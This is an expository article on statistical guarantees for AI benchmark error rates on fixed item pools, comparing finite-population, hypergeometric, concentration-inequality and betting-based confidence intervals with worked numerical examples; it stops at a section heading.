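# Statistical Guarantees for Error Estimates on Fixed Benchmark Item Sets

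## What a benchmark error rate estimates

A benchmark for an AI model is a finite list of questions, prompts or tasks, called items, with a rule for grading the model's response to each. People write or collect the items and seldom draw them at random from a larger set. A model's error rate on a benchmark is therefore an average over that list, though readers usually take it to describe the model's performance more broadly. Survey statisticians have studied how to draw conclusions about a whole population from a sample for about a century, and researchers have recently begun to apply their methods to language models.

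Suppose an evaluator has a pool of 1,000 curated questions but can score a model on only 200 of them. The model gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 10%. That figure could estimate three different things.

Pool error is the model's error rate over all 1,000 questions. The evaluator could compute it with enough money. The model has already failed 20 questions and 800 have not been scored, so pool error must be between 2% and 82%, without any statistical assumptions.

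Remainder error is the error rate over the 800 questions that the model has not yet answered. Pool error equals one fifth of the observed 10% plus four fifths of the remainder error. If the model would fail 100 of those 800 questions, the remainder error is 12.5% and the pool error is 12%. A bound on either error rate can be converted into a bound on the other. For example, an interval of 7% to 14% for pool error becomes 6.25% to 15% for remainder error.

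Population error is the expected error on new questions from a larger source, such as every question the same authors might have written, or the requests that users will send next year. Statisticians call this source a superpopulation, and it is often hypothetical. Those two examples could have very different error rates, so an evaluator making a claim about population error has to name the population. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes the same point about rankings, noting that one set of runs can yield a success rate on the observed mix of tasks or a success rate reweighted to a stated target population, and that a ranking by one is no evidence of the ranking by the other.

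*Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) describes an older example from industrial statistics. The owner of a machine that makes bolts may ask how many bolts in a box of 100 are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine produces on average. Testing every bolt in the box answers the first question but not the second, because the next box will differ. The analogy makes benchmarks look somewhat better than they are, since a machine repeats one process and a team of question writers may not.

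### Where the probability comes from

A confidence interval around the 10% requires a random process, which the evaluator can supply by sampling the questions at random. In simple random sampling without replacement, she chooses 200 of the 1,000 questions so that every set of 200 is equally likely, for instance by shuffling the list with a random number generator and scoring the first 200. The draws are slightly dependent. If the model would fail 100 of the 1,000 questions, it fails the first question drawn with probability 100/1,000, and if it fails that one, it fails the second with probability 99/999.

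Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sampling means that each of the 1,000 questions was generated by a separate draw from a single distribution. This holds when a program fills an arithmetic template with random numbers, but not when a committee writes questions, removes near-duplicates and adds harder ones where models do too well.

Exchangeability is a weaker property that lies between the two. It means that reordering the items leaves all probabilities unchanged. I.i.d. items are exchangeable, but so is any fixed list after a uniform shuffle, whatever it contains, because the question in position 7 is then as likely to be a failure as the question in position 900. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses exchangeability to obtain guarantees for parts of a finite collection. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 questions concern chemistry and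 that 64 of these are among the 200. Given that count, the 64 are a simple random sample of the 300, so the evaluator can make a separate claim about chemistry, provided that she defined the subgroup without looking at the results.

Coverage is how often an interval procedure produces an interval that contains the true value, and the confidence level, commonly 95%, is the coverage the evaluator claims. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, define it for a fixed bank of questions: over repeated runs of the evaluation procedure, a 95% interval contains the model's true accuracy on the whole bank at least 95% of the time. In the example, one could in principle list every possible set of 200 questions (the number of sets has 216 digits), compute the interval from each, and count how many contain the pool error. The 95% describes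 the procedure, since the single interval the evaluator publishes either contains the pool error or does not.

This reasoning is called design-based inference. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) compares it with the superpopulation view. Design-based inference treats the population as finite and the outcomes as constants, so all randomness comes from how the researcher selects units to measure. Whether the model fails question 412 is fixed, and chance only determines whether that question is among the 200 measured. The superpopulation view treats the 1,000 questions themselves as draws from a distribution, and the target is a parameter of that distribution.

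Both accounts give the same point estimate, 10% in the example, but different variances. The design-based variance includes the factor 1 − n/N, the finite-population correction, where n is the number of items scored and N is the size of the pool. The factor is 0.8 for 200 items out of 1,000, and it falls to zero when n reaches N. Mozer points out that the two variances are nearly equal when the pool is far larger than the sample. The accounts still have different targets, and an interval for one target need not have correct coverage for the other.

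*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces the split between finite-population and superpopulation reasoning to the beginnings of modern statistics. Neyman in 1923 and Bowley in 1926 reasoned about finite populations, while Student in 1908 assumed an indefinitely large one and remarked in a footnote that it "need not actually exist". Whether assuming a superpopulation does harm depends on the use. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026), which concerns online experiments, notes that superpopulation assumptions are typically unverifiable and can be fragile when the sampling was not random. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) goes further and objects to the habit, common in machine learning, of assuming a true distribution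 behind every dataset. It argues that this habit makes predictions seem objective, whereas modeling finite populations directly requires stating assumptions that others can test.

The objection is especially strong for benchmarks. Wu and colleagues decline to assume i.i.d. questions because curated suites often contain adversarial and edge cases and need not represent any superpopulation of user queries. However, the design-based account requires the evaluator to actually choose questions at random. If she scores the first 200 questions in the file, or the 200 cheapest to run, its theorems don't apply, and the other 800 could be harder by any amount.

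### Miller's proposal and later work

The superpopulation view entered language model evaluation chiefly through *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that later work on the subject regularly starts from. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen superpopulation. This assumption lets an analyst draw conclusions about the skill the questions test as well as about the questions themselves.

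Formally, Miller writes the score on question i as s_i = x_i + ε_i. Here x_i is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and ε_i is the deviation of one attempt from that average. For n independently drawn questions the variance of the mean score is

Var(mean score) = [Var(x) + E(σ_i²)] / n

where Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and E(σ_i²) is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question. An evaluator who asks each question K times and averages the answers divides E(σ_i²) by K and leaves Var(x) untouched. In Miller's worked example the success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ_i²) is 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third. Even an unlimited number cannot cut it by more than two thirds, and the rest yields only to more questions. (Miller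 also treats questions that come in related groups, which need a larger standard error.)

An illustrative table in the paper shows the effect of the supposition. A fictional model answers all 5,000 questions in MATH, a mathematical reasoning benchmark, and scores 65.5% with a standard error of 0.7 points. Because no questions are left unscored, the standard error describes how far the score might move if someone drew another 5,000 questions from the same source and ran the model on those.

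Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts of Miller's variance data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers. Wang argues that only prediction noise matters if one cares about a specific set of questions, but thinks such cases are rare. Examples are a driving theory test with published questions and a list of important open problems. Most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, so data noise must be included. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both answer deterministically. B is certainly better on these 100 questions. But if A has an even chance of answering a new question of the same kind correctly, its score on 100 new questions has a standard deviation of 5 questions, so a lead of 2 is little evidence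 that B is better at such questions in general.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) officially adopted this distinction in February 2026. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark). In our earlier terms, benchmark accuracy is one minus pool error, and generalized accuracy is one minus population error. They applied both measures to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, illustrates the consequences with GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are valid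 for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. Treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent trials gave intervals that were, at the median, about 2.05 times too narrow for claims about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for claims about the 99 problems themselves. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

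In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) takes the fixed benchmark as the target for reports on a published test, comparisons of two models on the same problems, and audits of an item bank, and the superpopulation as the target when the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks. Wang is probably right that most readers of a leaderboard have the wider class in mind, but that does not make the questions a random sample of it. Zhou and colleagues concede this about their own study. They took the most recent public problems, which amounts to a census of one window of time, and they call the superpopulation reading an idealisation. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), which models tasks as independent draws, describes this as "a modeling assumption, not a guarantee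 of benchmark construction", and adds that more attempts at the same tasks cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives conditions that are together sufficient for inferring expected error from observed error. The evaluation data must be independent of the models (for instance, nobody trained on them), i.i.d., and large enough in number. The paper also allows weaker versions of each condition. For example, a random sample from an underlying population may replace i.i.d. data. The evaluator with 1,000 questions can draw such a sample from the pool, but usually not from anything beyond it.

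### Two errors in one estimate

The distance between the observed 10% and the population error splits exactly into two parts:

scored error − population error = (scored error − pool error) + (pool error − population error)

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, use this identity to extend a finite-population method to superpopulations. They call its two parts finite-population sampling error and superpopulation error. The first arises because the evaluator scored only some of the pool, and the second arises only if the pool is itself a sample. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) uses the same structure in its probability model, where the finite population is a random draw and the researcher then samples from it by a known rule.

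Assume for the moment that the 1,000 questions were i.i.d. draws and that the population error is 10%. The variance of the error rate on the 200 scored questions around the population error is then 0.1 × 0.9 / 200 = 0.00045, a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. Of this variance, 0.00036 is finite-population sampling error (a standard error of 1.9 points) and 0.00009 is superpopulation error (0.95 points). Scoring the other 800 questions would remove the first component and leave the second unchanged. Without the i.i.d. assumption, the 1.9 points is still valid as a design-based standard error, up to a small change from using the pool's own error rate, but the 0.95 points is no longer justified. The formula would still give 0.95 points if the question writers had favoured trick questions and the true gap between pool and population were 20 points.

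When the evaluator scores every item, finite-population sampling error is zero. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a study of shortening benchmarks by random selection, notes that all errors vanish in the boundary case where the subset is the whole benchmark. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) makes a related point about using language models to screen abstracts for systematic reviews. It argues that a researcher who has the true and predicted class of every abstract holds the complete population, so sampling error has no meaning, and anyone who reports a confidence interval must say which population it concerns. The same holds for a fully scored benchmark, whose error bar can refer to a superpopulation, to randomness in the model's outputs, or to grading mistakes.

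Language models normally generate text by sampling, so the same model may pass a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the single-run success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. It also reports that code generation is not deterministic even when the sampling temperature, which controls how freely the model varies its wording, is set to zero.

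How much this matters for a given pool depends on how many items the model answers inconsistently. Suppose that of the 1,000 questions, the model always answers 850 correctly, always fails 50, and fails the other 100 half the time. A full pass produces 100 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 5, or half a percentage point. The ordinary binomial formula gives 0.95 points because it treats the fixed difference between easy and hard questions as chance variation. Ye describes the limiting case, in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The score is then 50% on every run, but an interval calibrated for i.i.d. items still has substantial width. Real benchmarks can come fairly close to this. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, models passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems, and unlimited repetition could have narrowed an interval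 for new problems by only 14% for the median model. Those figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature, and more varied sampling would raise the share of items with inconsistent results.

When outputs are random, the evaluator must also decide whether pool error means the error rate in one complete pass over the pool or the average of the items' failure probabilities, which is the long-run error rate over repeated passes. Design-based reasoning applies directly to the single pass. If each question's random seed is treated as fixed before the shuffle, every question has a definite outcome, scored or not, and the evaluator's selection is again the only source of randomness. This requires that the selection not influence the outcomes. To estimate the long-run average, the evaluator must also allow for prediction noise. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a reduced test set for detecting money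 laundering, reports the spread between five runs and the design-based sampling error in separate columns. Neither was uniformly larger, and the intervals for sampling error expressly exclude uncertainty about future runs.

Every error rate defined above depends on the grader's verdicts, which can be wrong. LeetCode's hidden tests, for example, are not exhaustive, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so the judge may accept a faulty program. Their variance model does not account for such mistakes. Scoring more items, or the same items more often, brings the estimate closer to the error rate that grading the whole pool would give, which includes the grader's consistent mistakes.

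An evaluator who shuffles the pool knows the exact selection probabilities, and she can run the model repeatedly to see how its answers vary. She has no comparable way to learn about the process that produced the items. The question is therefore which of these errors a theorem can bound without assuming that the items are i.i.d., and how tight the bound is for a pool of a few hundred or a few thousand items.

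## Intervals for a model fixed in advance

In the simplest case, the evaluator fixes the model, the prompt and the grader before drawing the items to score. Each of the N items in the pool then has a definite outcome (for a model with random outputs, its outcome in one pass with fixed seeds). The model fails an unknown number K of them, so the pool error is K/N. Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2004) study this setting for classifiers in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*. They assume nothing about the source of the list of points, and the only randomness is in the choice of a subset.

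"Fixed in advance" means fixed before the draw, so the model may have trained on part of the pool. If it memorised the answers to 300 of the 1,000 questions, K is smaller, and a random draw still estimates that smaller K correctly, although K/N is then an even poorer guide to the error rate on new questions. If the evaluator tries ten prompts on the scored items and reports the best one, her choice depends on the draw, so she loses the guarantees below and needs wider bounds.

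### The distribution of the error count

Take a pool of 10 items of which the model fails 3, and draw 4. There are 210 possible sets of four, all equally likely. To build a set with exactly one failure, one picks 1 of the 3 failures and 3 of the 7 passes, which can happen in 3 × 35 = 105 ways, so the probability of finding one failure is 1/2. The same counting gives the general formula

P(X = x) = C(K, x) · C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n)

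where X is the number of failures among the n scored items and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution.

The formula uses no information about the items beyond N, n and K. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 questions are rewordings of a single question and that the model fails all of them. They add 60 to K but don't change the number of ways to choose 200 questions. Miller's standard errors have to grow here, because 60 rewordings carry little more information about his superpopulation than one question. Estimating pool error requires no such adjustment, as long as the evaluator draws questions individually rather than in groups.

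With K = 100 and n = 200, the expected number of failures is 20 and the standard deviation is 3.8. If questions were drawn independently, so the same one could be picked twice, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be 4.2.

The evaluator, who found 20 failures, can compute an interval by testing every possible value of K. She keeps a value if the probability of finding 20 or fewer failures and the probability of finding 20 or more are both above 2.5%. The probability of 20 or fewer is 2.51% at K = 145 and about 2.3% at K = 146, so 145 is the largest value she keeps. The probability of 20 or more is 2.6% at K = 66 and about 2.2% at K = 65, so 66 is the smallest. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from 66 to 145 failures, or 6.6% to 14.5% of the pool.

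The procedure excludes the true K only when the observed count falls in one of two tails, each of which has probability at most 2.5% under the true K. Coverage is therefore at least 95% for every pool, and usually somewhat higher because counts are whole numbers. The corresponding exact interval for independent draws is about a tenth wider, running from 6.2% to 15.0%.

### Bounds in closed form

Exact inversion needs a computer and a grader that returns only pass or fail. Several older inequalities apply to any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit, and their formulas show how the interval's width depends on n and N.

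In 1963, Wassily Hoeffding compared the total score from n draws without replacement with the total from n draws with replacement from the same pool. He showed that for every continuous convex function f, the expected value of f applied to the total is no larger without replacement than with it. Replacement allows the same item to be drawn again, which can only spread the total out. Bardenet and Maillard (2013) explain in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* how this result yields a bound. Here, μ is the pool error and ε is a deviation.

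1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the scored error exceeds μ by at least ε is at most e^(−λnε) times the expected value of e^(λ(total − nμ)), for any positive λ.
2. The exponential function is convex, so the evaluator may replace that expected value with the one for independent draws, which is a product of n equal factors.
3. For scores between 0 and 1, each factor is at most e^(λ²/8).
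4. The choice λ = 4ε makes the bound smallest and gives exp(−2nε²).

Allowing half of α for each direction gives a half-width of √(log(2/α) / (2n)), where α is the permitted error probability, here 0.05, and log is the natural logarithm. With n = 200 this is 0.096, so the interval runs from 0.4% to 19.6%. Counting alone gives a better lower bound, because the 20 known failures already put the pool error at 2% or more. The half-width also does not depend on N, so an evaluator who scored all 1,000 questions would still get a half-width of 4.3 percentage points, even though she would know the pool error exactly.

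Serfling (1974), in *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement*, brought in the sampling fraction. His half-width is

√( (1 − (n−1)/N) · log(2/α) / 2n )

The proof, which Bardenet and Maillard restate, tracks the error rate among the items not yet drawn. Drawing an item at random leaves that rate unchanged on average. With 100 failures among 1,000 items, the rate becomes 99/999 with probability 0.1 and 100/999 with probability 0.9, which averages to 10%. A sequence with this property is a martingale. The kth draw can move the rate only within a range of 1/(N − k), and summing the contributions of n draws replaces the n in Hoeffding's argument with n(1 − (n−1)/N). In the example, the factor 1 − (n−1)/N is 0.801, and the half-width falls from 9.6 to 8.6 points.

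Serfling's bound is slightly loose near the end of the pool, because its factor is 1/N rather than zero when n equals N. Bardenet and Maillard apply the argument in reverse, starting from the complete pool, and obtain the factor (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n), which does reach zero. This factor is smaller than Serfling's once the evaluator has scored more than half the pool. At 200 of 1,000 items it is 0.804, and Serfling's is still smaller. One application of the reverse argument also covers every larger sample. With probability of at least 95%, the observed error rate lies within 8.6 points of the pool error at 200 items and at every later stage of the same shuffle.

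For pass-or-fail outcomes, the factor can be exactly 1 − n/N. *Finite sampling inequalities* (2015) reports such a bound for hypergeometric counts, and Greene and Wellner (2015) prove it in *Exponential Bounds for the Hypergeometric Distribution*. At most benchmark sizes, the change from 0.801 to 0.8 makes no noticeable difference. Greene and Wellner also extend a 1973 result of Kemperman's: among pools of scores between 0 and 1, the total varies most for those made up only of zeros and ones, so partial credit does not make sampling riskier.

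### Using the variance

The bounds so far use only the range of the scores, so they must allow for the worst case, a pool in which the model fails half the items. The variance of pass-or-fail outcomes is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 at an error rate of 50% but 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. Bardenet and Maillard derive a bound that takes advantage of this. Shekhar and Ramdas (2026), in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*, state its half-width as

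σ √( 2(1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n) log(2/α) / n ) + ( 4/3 + √( (N/(n+1) − 1)(1 − n/N) ) ) · log(2/α) / n

with σ the standard deviation of the scores in the pool. The term with σ shrinks like 1/√n. The other term depends on the range of the scores and shrinks like 1/n, so it matters most in small samples. In the running example σ is about 0.3 and the leading term is 5.2 points, but the remaining term adds several more, and the total is no better than Serfling's 8.6.

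The variance-sensitive interval is narrower than Serfling's for larger pools with few failures. If an evaluator scores 2,000 of 10,000 items and the pool error is 1%, its half-width is about 1 point, compared with 2.7 for Serfling's. In a simulation with pools of 10,000, Bardenet and Maillard found that using the variance helped when about a tenth of the values were ones but not when about half were. The formula requires σ, which the evaluator does not know, so Bardenet and Maillard also give an empirical version that uses the sample's standard deviation instead and adds terms to account for the substitution.

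The interval that survey textbooks teach uses the variance without any such surcharge. The N scores in the pool have a fixed total, so a high score on one draw makes the others slightly lower on average, and any two draws have covariance −σ²/(N − 1). Adding up the n variances and n(n − 1) covariances gives a standard error for the sample mean of

σ √( (N − n) / (n(N − 1)) )

This is the finite-population correction in its exact form. The evaluator estimates σ from her sample, which for pass-or-fail scores gives

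p̂ ± 1.96 √( (1 − n/N) · p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1) )

where p̂ is the observed error rate. In the example the standard error is 1.9 points and the half-width 3.7, for an interval of 6.3% to 13.7%.

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and is justified by a limit theorem, which says that the distribution of the sample mean gets closer to normal as the pool and the sample both grow. At a particular n and N, 95% coverage is not guaranteed, and on small samples it can fall well short. For the same data, both limits of the exact interval are higher, and the upper limit, which matters most for a safety claim, is 14.5% rather than 13.7%. The difference arises because a hypergeometric count with a low mean has a longer tail on the high side, which a symmetric interval ignores.

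Hoeffding's half-width is 2.6 times the normal one. This ratio is the product of three factors. Hoeffding's bound uses a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of the pool's 0.3, a factor of 1.67. Its multiplier is √(2 log 40) = 2.72 instead of the normal interval's 1.96, a factor of 1.39, because Markov's inequality overstates the probability of large deviations. It also omits the finite-population correction, a factor of 1.12. Serfling's refinement removes only this last factor, so it helps little at a sampling fraction of one fifth.

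### From the pool to the unscored items

The four intervals below are for 20 failures among 200 items evaluated from a set of 1,000. Their limits exclude values that the known outcomes rule out.

| Method | Pool error | Remainder error | Coverage of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hypergeometric | 6.6% to 14.5% | 5.8% to 15.6% | yes, for pass-or-fail scores |
| Hoeffding | 2.0% to 19.6% | 0% to 22.0% | yes, for scores from 0 to 1 |
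| Serfling | 2.0% to 18.6% | 0% to 20.7% | yes, for scores from 0 to 1 |
| Normal with correction | 6.3% to 13.7% | 5.3% to 14.7% | only approximately |

To get the limits for remainder error, subtract the failures already found from the limits on failures in the pool. If the pool contains between 66 and 145 failures and the evaluator has found 20, then between 46 and 125 are left among the 800 unscored items. Derbeko and colleagues state the general rule that the pool error exceeds the scored error by at most c exactly when the remainder error exceeds the scored error by at most c · N/(N − n). Here N/(N − n) is 1.25, so the remainder error is 1.25 times as far from the observed 10% as the pool error is.

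The multiplier becomes large when few items are left. If the evaluator scores 900 of the 1,000 and finds 10% failures, the normal half-width for pool error is only 0.6 points, but the multiplier is 10 and the half-width for the last 100 items is 6.2 points. Substituting the rule into the standard error gives, to a close approximation,

√( μ(1 − μ) · (1/n + 1/(N − n)) )

for the difference between scored error and remainder error. This is smallest when the evaluator scores exactly half the pool, where the half-width is 3.7 points. Beyond that point, further scoring makes the pool error more certain and the error rate on the dwindling remainder less so. An evaluator who wants to know how the model does on items she will not score, for instance because each needs an expensive human judgment, should not expect a larger sample always to narrow that interval.

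### When the model makes no errors

Suppose instead that the model passes all 200 questions. The natural claim is then an upper limit, so the whole 5% goes to one side. The probability of finding no failures when the pool contains K is

(800/1000) · (799/999) · … · ((801 − K)/(1001 − K))

For K = 13 this is 5.4%, and for K = 14 it is 4.3%. The evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the pool contains at most 13 failures, an error rate of at most 1.3%. All 13 would have to be among the 800 unscored questions, making up 1.6% of them.

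For independent draws, the upper limit solves (1 − p)^200 = 0.05, which gives 1.49%. The common "rule of three" approximates this as 3/200, or 1.5%. The rule is also safe for pool error, but its limit is slightly higher than necessary here, and the excess grows as the sample takes up more of the pool. The other methods do badly. Serfling's one-sided bound is 7.7%, because its margin is the same whatever the error rate in the sample. The normal interval has zero width because p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so it implies that the pool contains no failures.

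An evaluator who had planned a two-sided interval, with 2.5% on each side, would get an upper limit of 16 failures from the same data. She has to choose between the one-sided limit and the two-sided interval before she sees the results. If she chooses the one-sided limit only because no failures turned up, the combined procedure may have less than its stated coverage.

### Stopping at any time

The exact and normal intervals require a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator might prefer to score items one by one and stop when the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. If she recomputes an exact 95% interval after every 20 items and stops the first time its upper limit falls below 15%, she gets many chances at a lucky sample, and the interval she reports no longer has guaranteed 95% coverage.

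Waudby-Smith and Ramdas solved this with a method based on betting, which Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, set out for sampling without replacement. For each candidate value m of the pool error, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the pool error is higher than m. Before the ith draw, the candidate implies a definite error rate among the items that remain:

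m_i = (N·m − failures so far) / (N − i + 1)

The gambler chooses a stake λ_i before he knows the next outcome X_i, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. His wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λ_i(X_i − m_i). The stake must lie between 0 and 1/m_i so that his wealth can't become negative. If m is the true pool error, X_i equals m_i on average and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that a player in a fair game of this kind ever multiplies his money by 40 is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. A second gambler bets that the pool error is lower than m. The evaluator rejects m if either gambler multiplies his starting wealth by 40, and the values of m that are not rejected form a set with coverage of at least 95%.

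Suppose m = 5%, or 50 failures in the pool, and the stake is always 1. On the first draw, a failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.95 and a pass multiplies it by 0.95. The game is fair because 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1. After 200 draws and 20 failures, if the candidate is correct, the last 800 items contain 30 failures, so m_i has dropped to 3.75%. If the 20 failures came at even intervals, the gambler now has more than 100 times his initial money, and the evaluator can reject 5%. The result also depends on the order of the draws. If all 20 failures had come at the end, the same stake would have left him with less than 40 times his initial money.

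Ville's inequality holds over the whole game, so the evaluator may check the interval after each item and stop for any reason. The resulting series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. Any rule for setting the stakes is valid if it uses only past outcomes, and the choice of rule affects only the intervals' width. The method also works unchanged with partial credit, because the game's fairness depends only on the average of the remaining scores.

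Being free to stop at any time makes the interval wider, since the sequence must also hold at 50 and 150 items. But earlier betting methods gave wider intervals than necessary even when the sample size was fixed in advance. For independent data, the approximation that Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas give for the logarithm of the gambler's wealth implies that the standard fixed-length strategy has a half-width of about σ√(2 log(2/α)/n) in large samples. At 95% confidence, this multiplies σ/√n by 2.72 instead of 1.96, the same 39% excess as in Hoeffding's bound.

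### How narrow can an interval be?

Two papers from 2026 try to close this gap. Shekhar and Ramdas ask whether there is a limit below which no valid interval can go, and answer for pools whose scores take a finite number of values. Their main quantity is a rate function. Let β = n/N be the sampling fraction, P the distribution of scores in the sample, Q the distribution in the pool, and R the distribution that the unscored items must then have, so that Q = βP + (1 − β)R. The rate is

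I(P, β, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + ((1 − β)/β) · KL(R‖Q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The probability of drawing a sample with distribution P from this pool is roughly e^(−n·I). For sampling with replacement only KL(P‖Q) would appear. The added part reflects the fact that an unusual sample leaves an unusual remainder behind, which makes it less likely still.

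The lower bound comes from the link between intervals and tests. A method that always gave short intervals could tell apart two pools with slightly different means, by checking which mean the interval contains. The rate function limits how well any test can tell them apart from n draws, so it also limits how short the intervals can be. Shekhar and Ramdas build an interval by inverting the rate function at the observed distribution, and prove that its width matches the lower bound up to constants.

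Both results concern very high confidence levels. For pass-or-fail scores and N = 1,000, the lower bound is above zero only if α is smaller than about 5 in 10 billion, so it does not constrain a 95% interval. The matching interval is valid at every confidence level, but its formula adds 2(k + 1)·log(N + 1) to log(2/α), where k is the number of possible scores. In the running example, this adds 41.5 to 3.7, and the interval runs from 2% to about 37%. The paper describes the direct practical utility of this interval as limited.

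They also offer a more usable interval for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. It simplifies sampling without replacement by treating each item as selected by an independent coin toss with probability n/N. If the tosses select exactly n items, those items are a simple random sample. Any event is therefore at most 1.18·√((1 − β)n) times as probable in the real sample as under the independent tosses, a factor of 15 in the example. In simulations with N = 1,000 and n = 500, the interval's width was between those of the normal interval and the empirical interval of Bardenet and Maillard. The strength of its guarantee is also between theirs. As pools grow, the interval misses only finitely often if the confidence level rises fast enough, but it has no stated coverage at a given N.

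A result by Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas is more useful for a fixed sample size. They start with the test that would be best after n draws if the data were normal. At each step, their gambler computes the probability p that this test will end in rejection, given the draws so far, and bets so that his wealth tracks p. The fraction of his wealth he stakes is proportional to φ(z)/p, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For sampling without replacement, the calculation accounts for the sample mean having to equal the pool mean when the pool runs out. They use the normal model only to choose the stakes. Coverage follows from the fairness of the game, so it holds for every pool and every n below N. As n and N grow in proportion, the interval's width approaches that of the normal interval with its finite-population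 correction.

The experiments compared 99% intervals on nine artificial pools of 4,000 scores, with 200 random orders at each of six sampling fractions from 10% to 90%. On the six standard pools, the new interval stayed close to the normal width and was narrower than the earlier betting interval throughout. The empirical interval of Bardenet and Maillard was so much wider that most of the plots omit it. In further pools of 50 to a million scores, with half of each sampled, the widths approached the normal width as the pools grew. An optional version that draws a random rejection threshold is narrower still, but two evaluators with the same data could then report different intervals.

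On the two pass-or-fail pools, the new interval closely matched the one from exact hypergeometric inversion, so there is no reason to abandon the exact method for ordinary benchmarks. The new interval is mainly useful for rubric scores and other partial credit, where exact inversion is not available. The pass-or-fail pools had error rates of 10% and 50%, so the comparison does not cover models that fail one item in a hundred or fewer, which matters for safety testing. The authors also describe their results as an empirical comparison, not a proof that no other method gives narrower intervals.

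### Choosing a method

For pass-or-fail grading with a sample size fixed in advance, the exact interval is the right default. It has guaranteed coverage, works with zero failures, and takes a fraction of a second to compute even for pools of many thousands of items. The normal interval is adequate for a quick report when the sample contains plenty of both passes and failures. For partial credit with a fixed sample size, the Gaussian-efficient betting interval has guaranteed coverage and is nearly the same width as the normal interval. A confidence sequence is the right choice when the evaluator wants to decide during sampling when to stop.

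Hoeffding's and Serfling's bounds remain useful for planning because their widths depend only on n, N and α. For a pool of 1,000, guaranteeing a half-width of 5 points at any error rate requires 738 items with Hoeffding's formula and 425 with Serfling's. The normal formula requires 278 in the worst case, a 50% error rate, but its coverage is not guaranteed. The closed-form bounds are also easier to extend to proofs covering many models at once than a table of hypergeometric probabilities is.

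All of these methods fail if the evaluator did not choose the items at random. The hypergeometric formula counts sets of 200 as equally likely. Serfling's martingale and the gambler's fair game both require that the next item have, on average, the same error rate as all those remaining. Suppose that the file lists easy questions first, that the model fails 20 of the first 200, and that it would fail 400 of the other 800. The pool error is 42%. An evaluator who scores the first 200 gets an exact interval of 6.6% to 14.5%, and she gets it again every time she repeats the procedure, so its coverage is zero. Scoring the first 400 would not repair the method, since the order of the file would still decide what she sees. (If she selects items with known but unequal probabilities, valid intervals exist, but they need other formulas.)

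Smaller departures cause the same kind of problem. An evaluator may shuffle properly but then reshuffle because the sample looks unrepresentative, or she may replace questions on which the model timed out with ones it completed. With such replacements, the interval describes only questions the model can complete in time, which may be easier for it. If 10 of the 200 responses are missing, she can keep the original sample and count the missing responses as failures when computing the upper limit and as passes when computing the lower limit. This widens the interval and keeps its coverage at least 95%.

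## Bounds for a model chosen with the scored items

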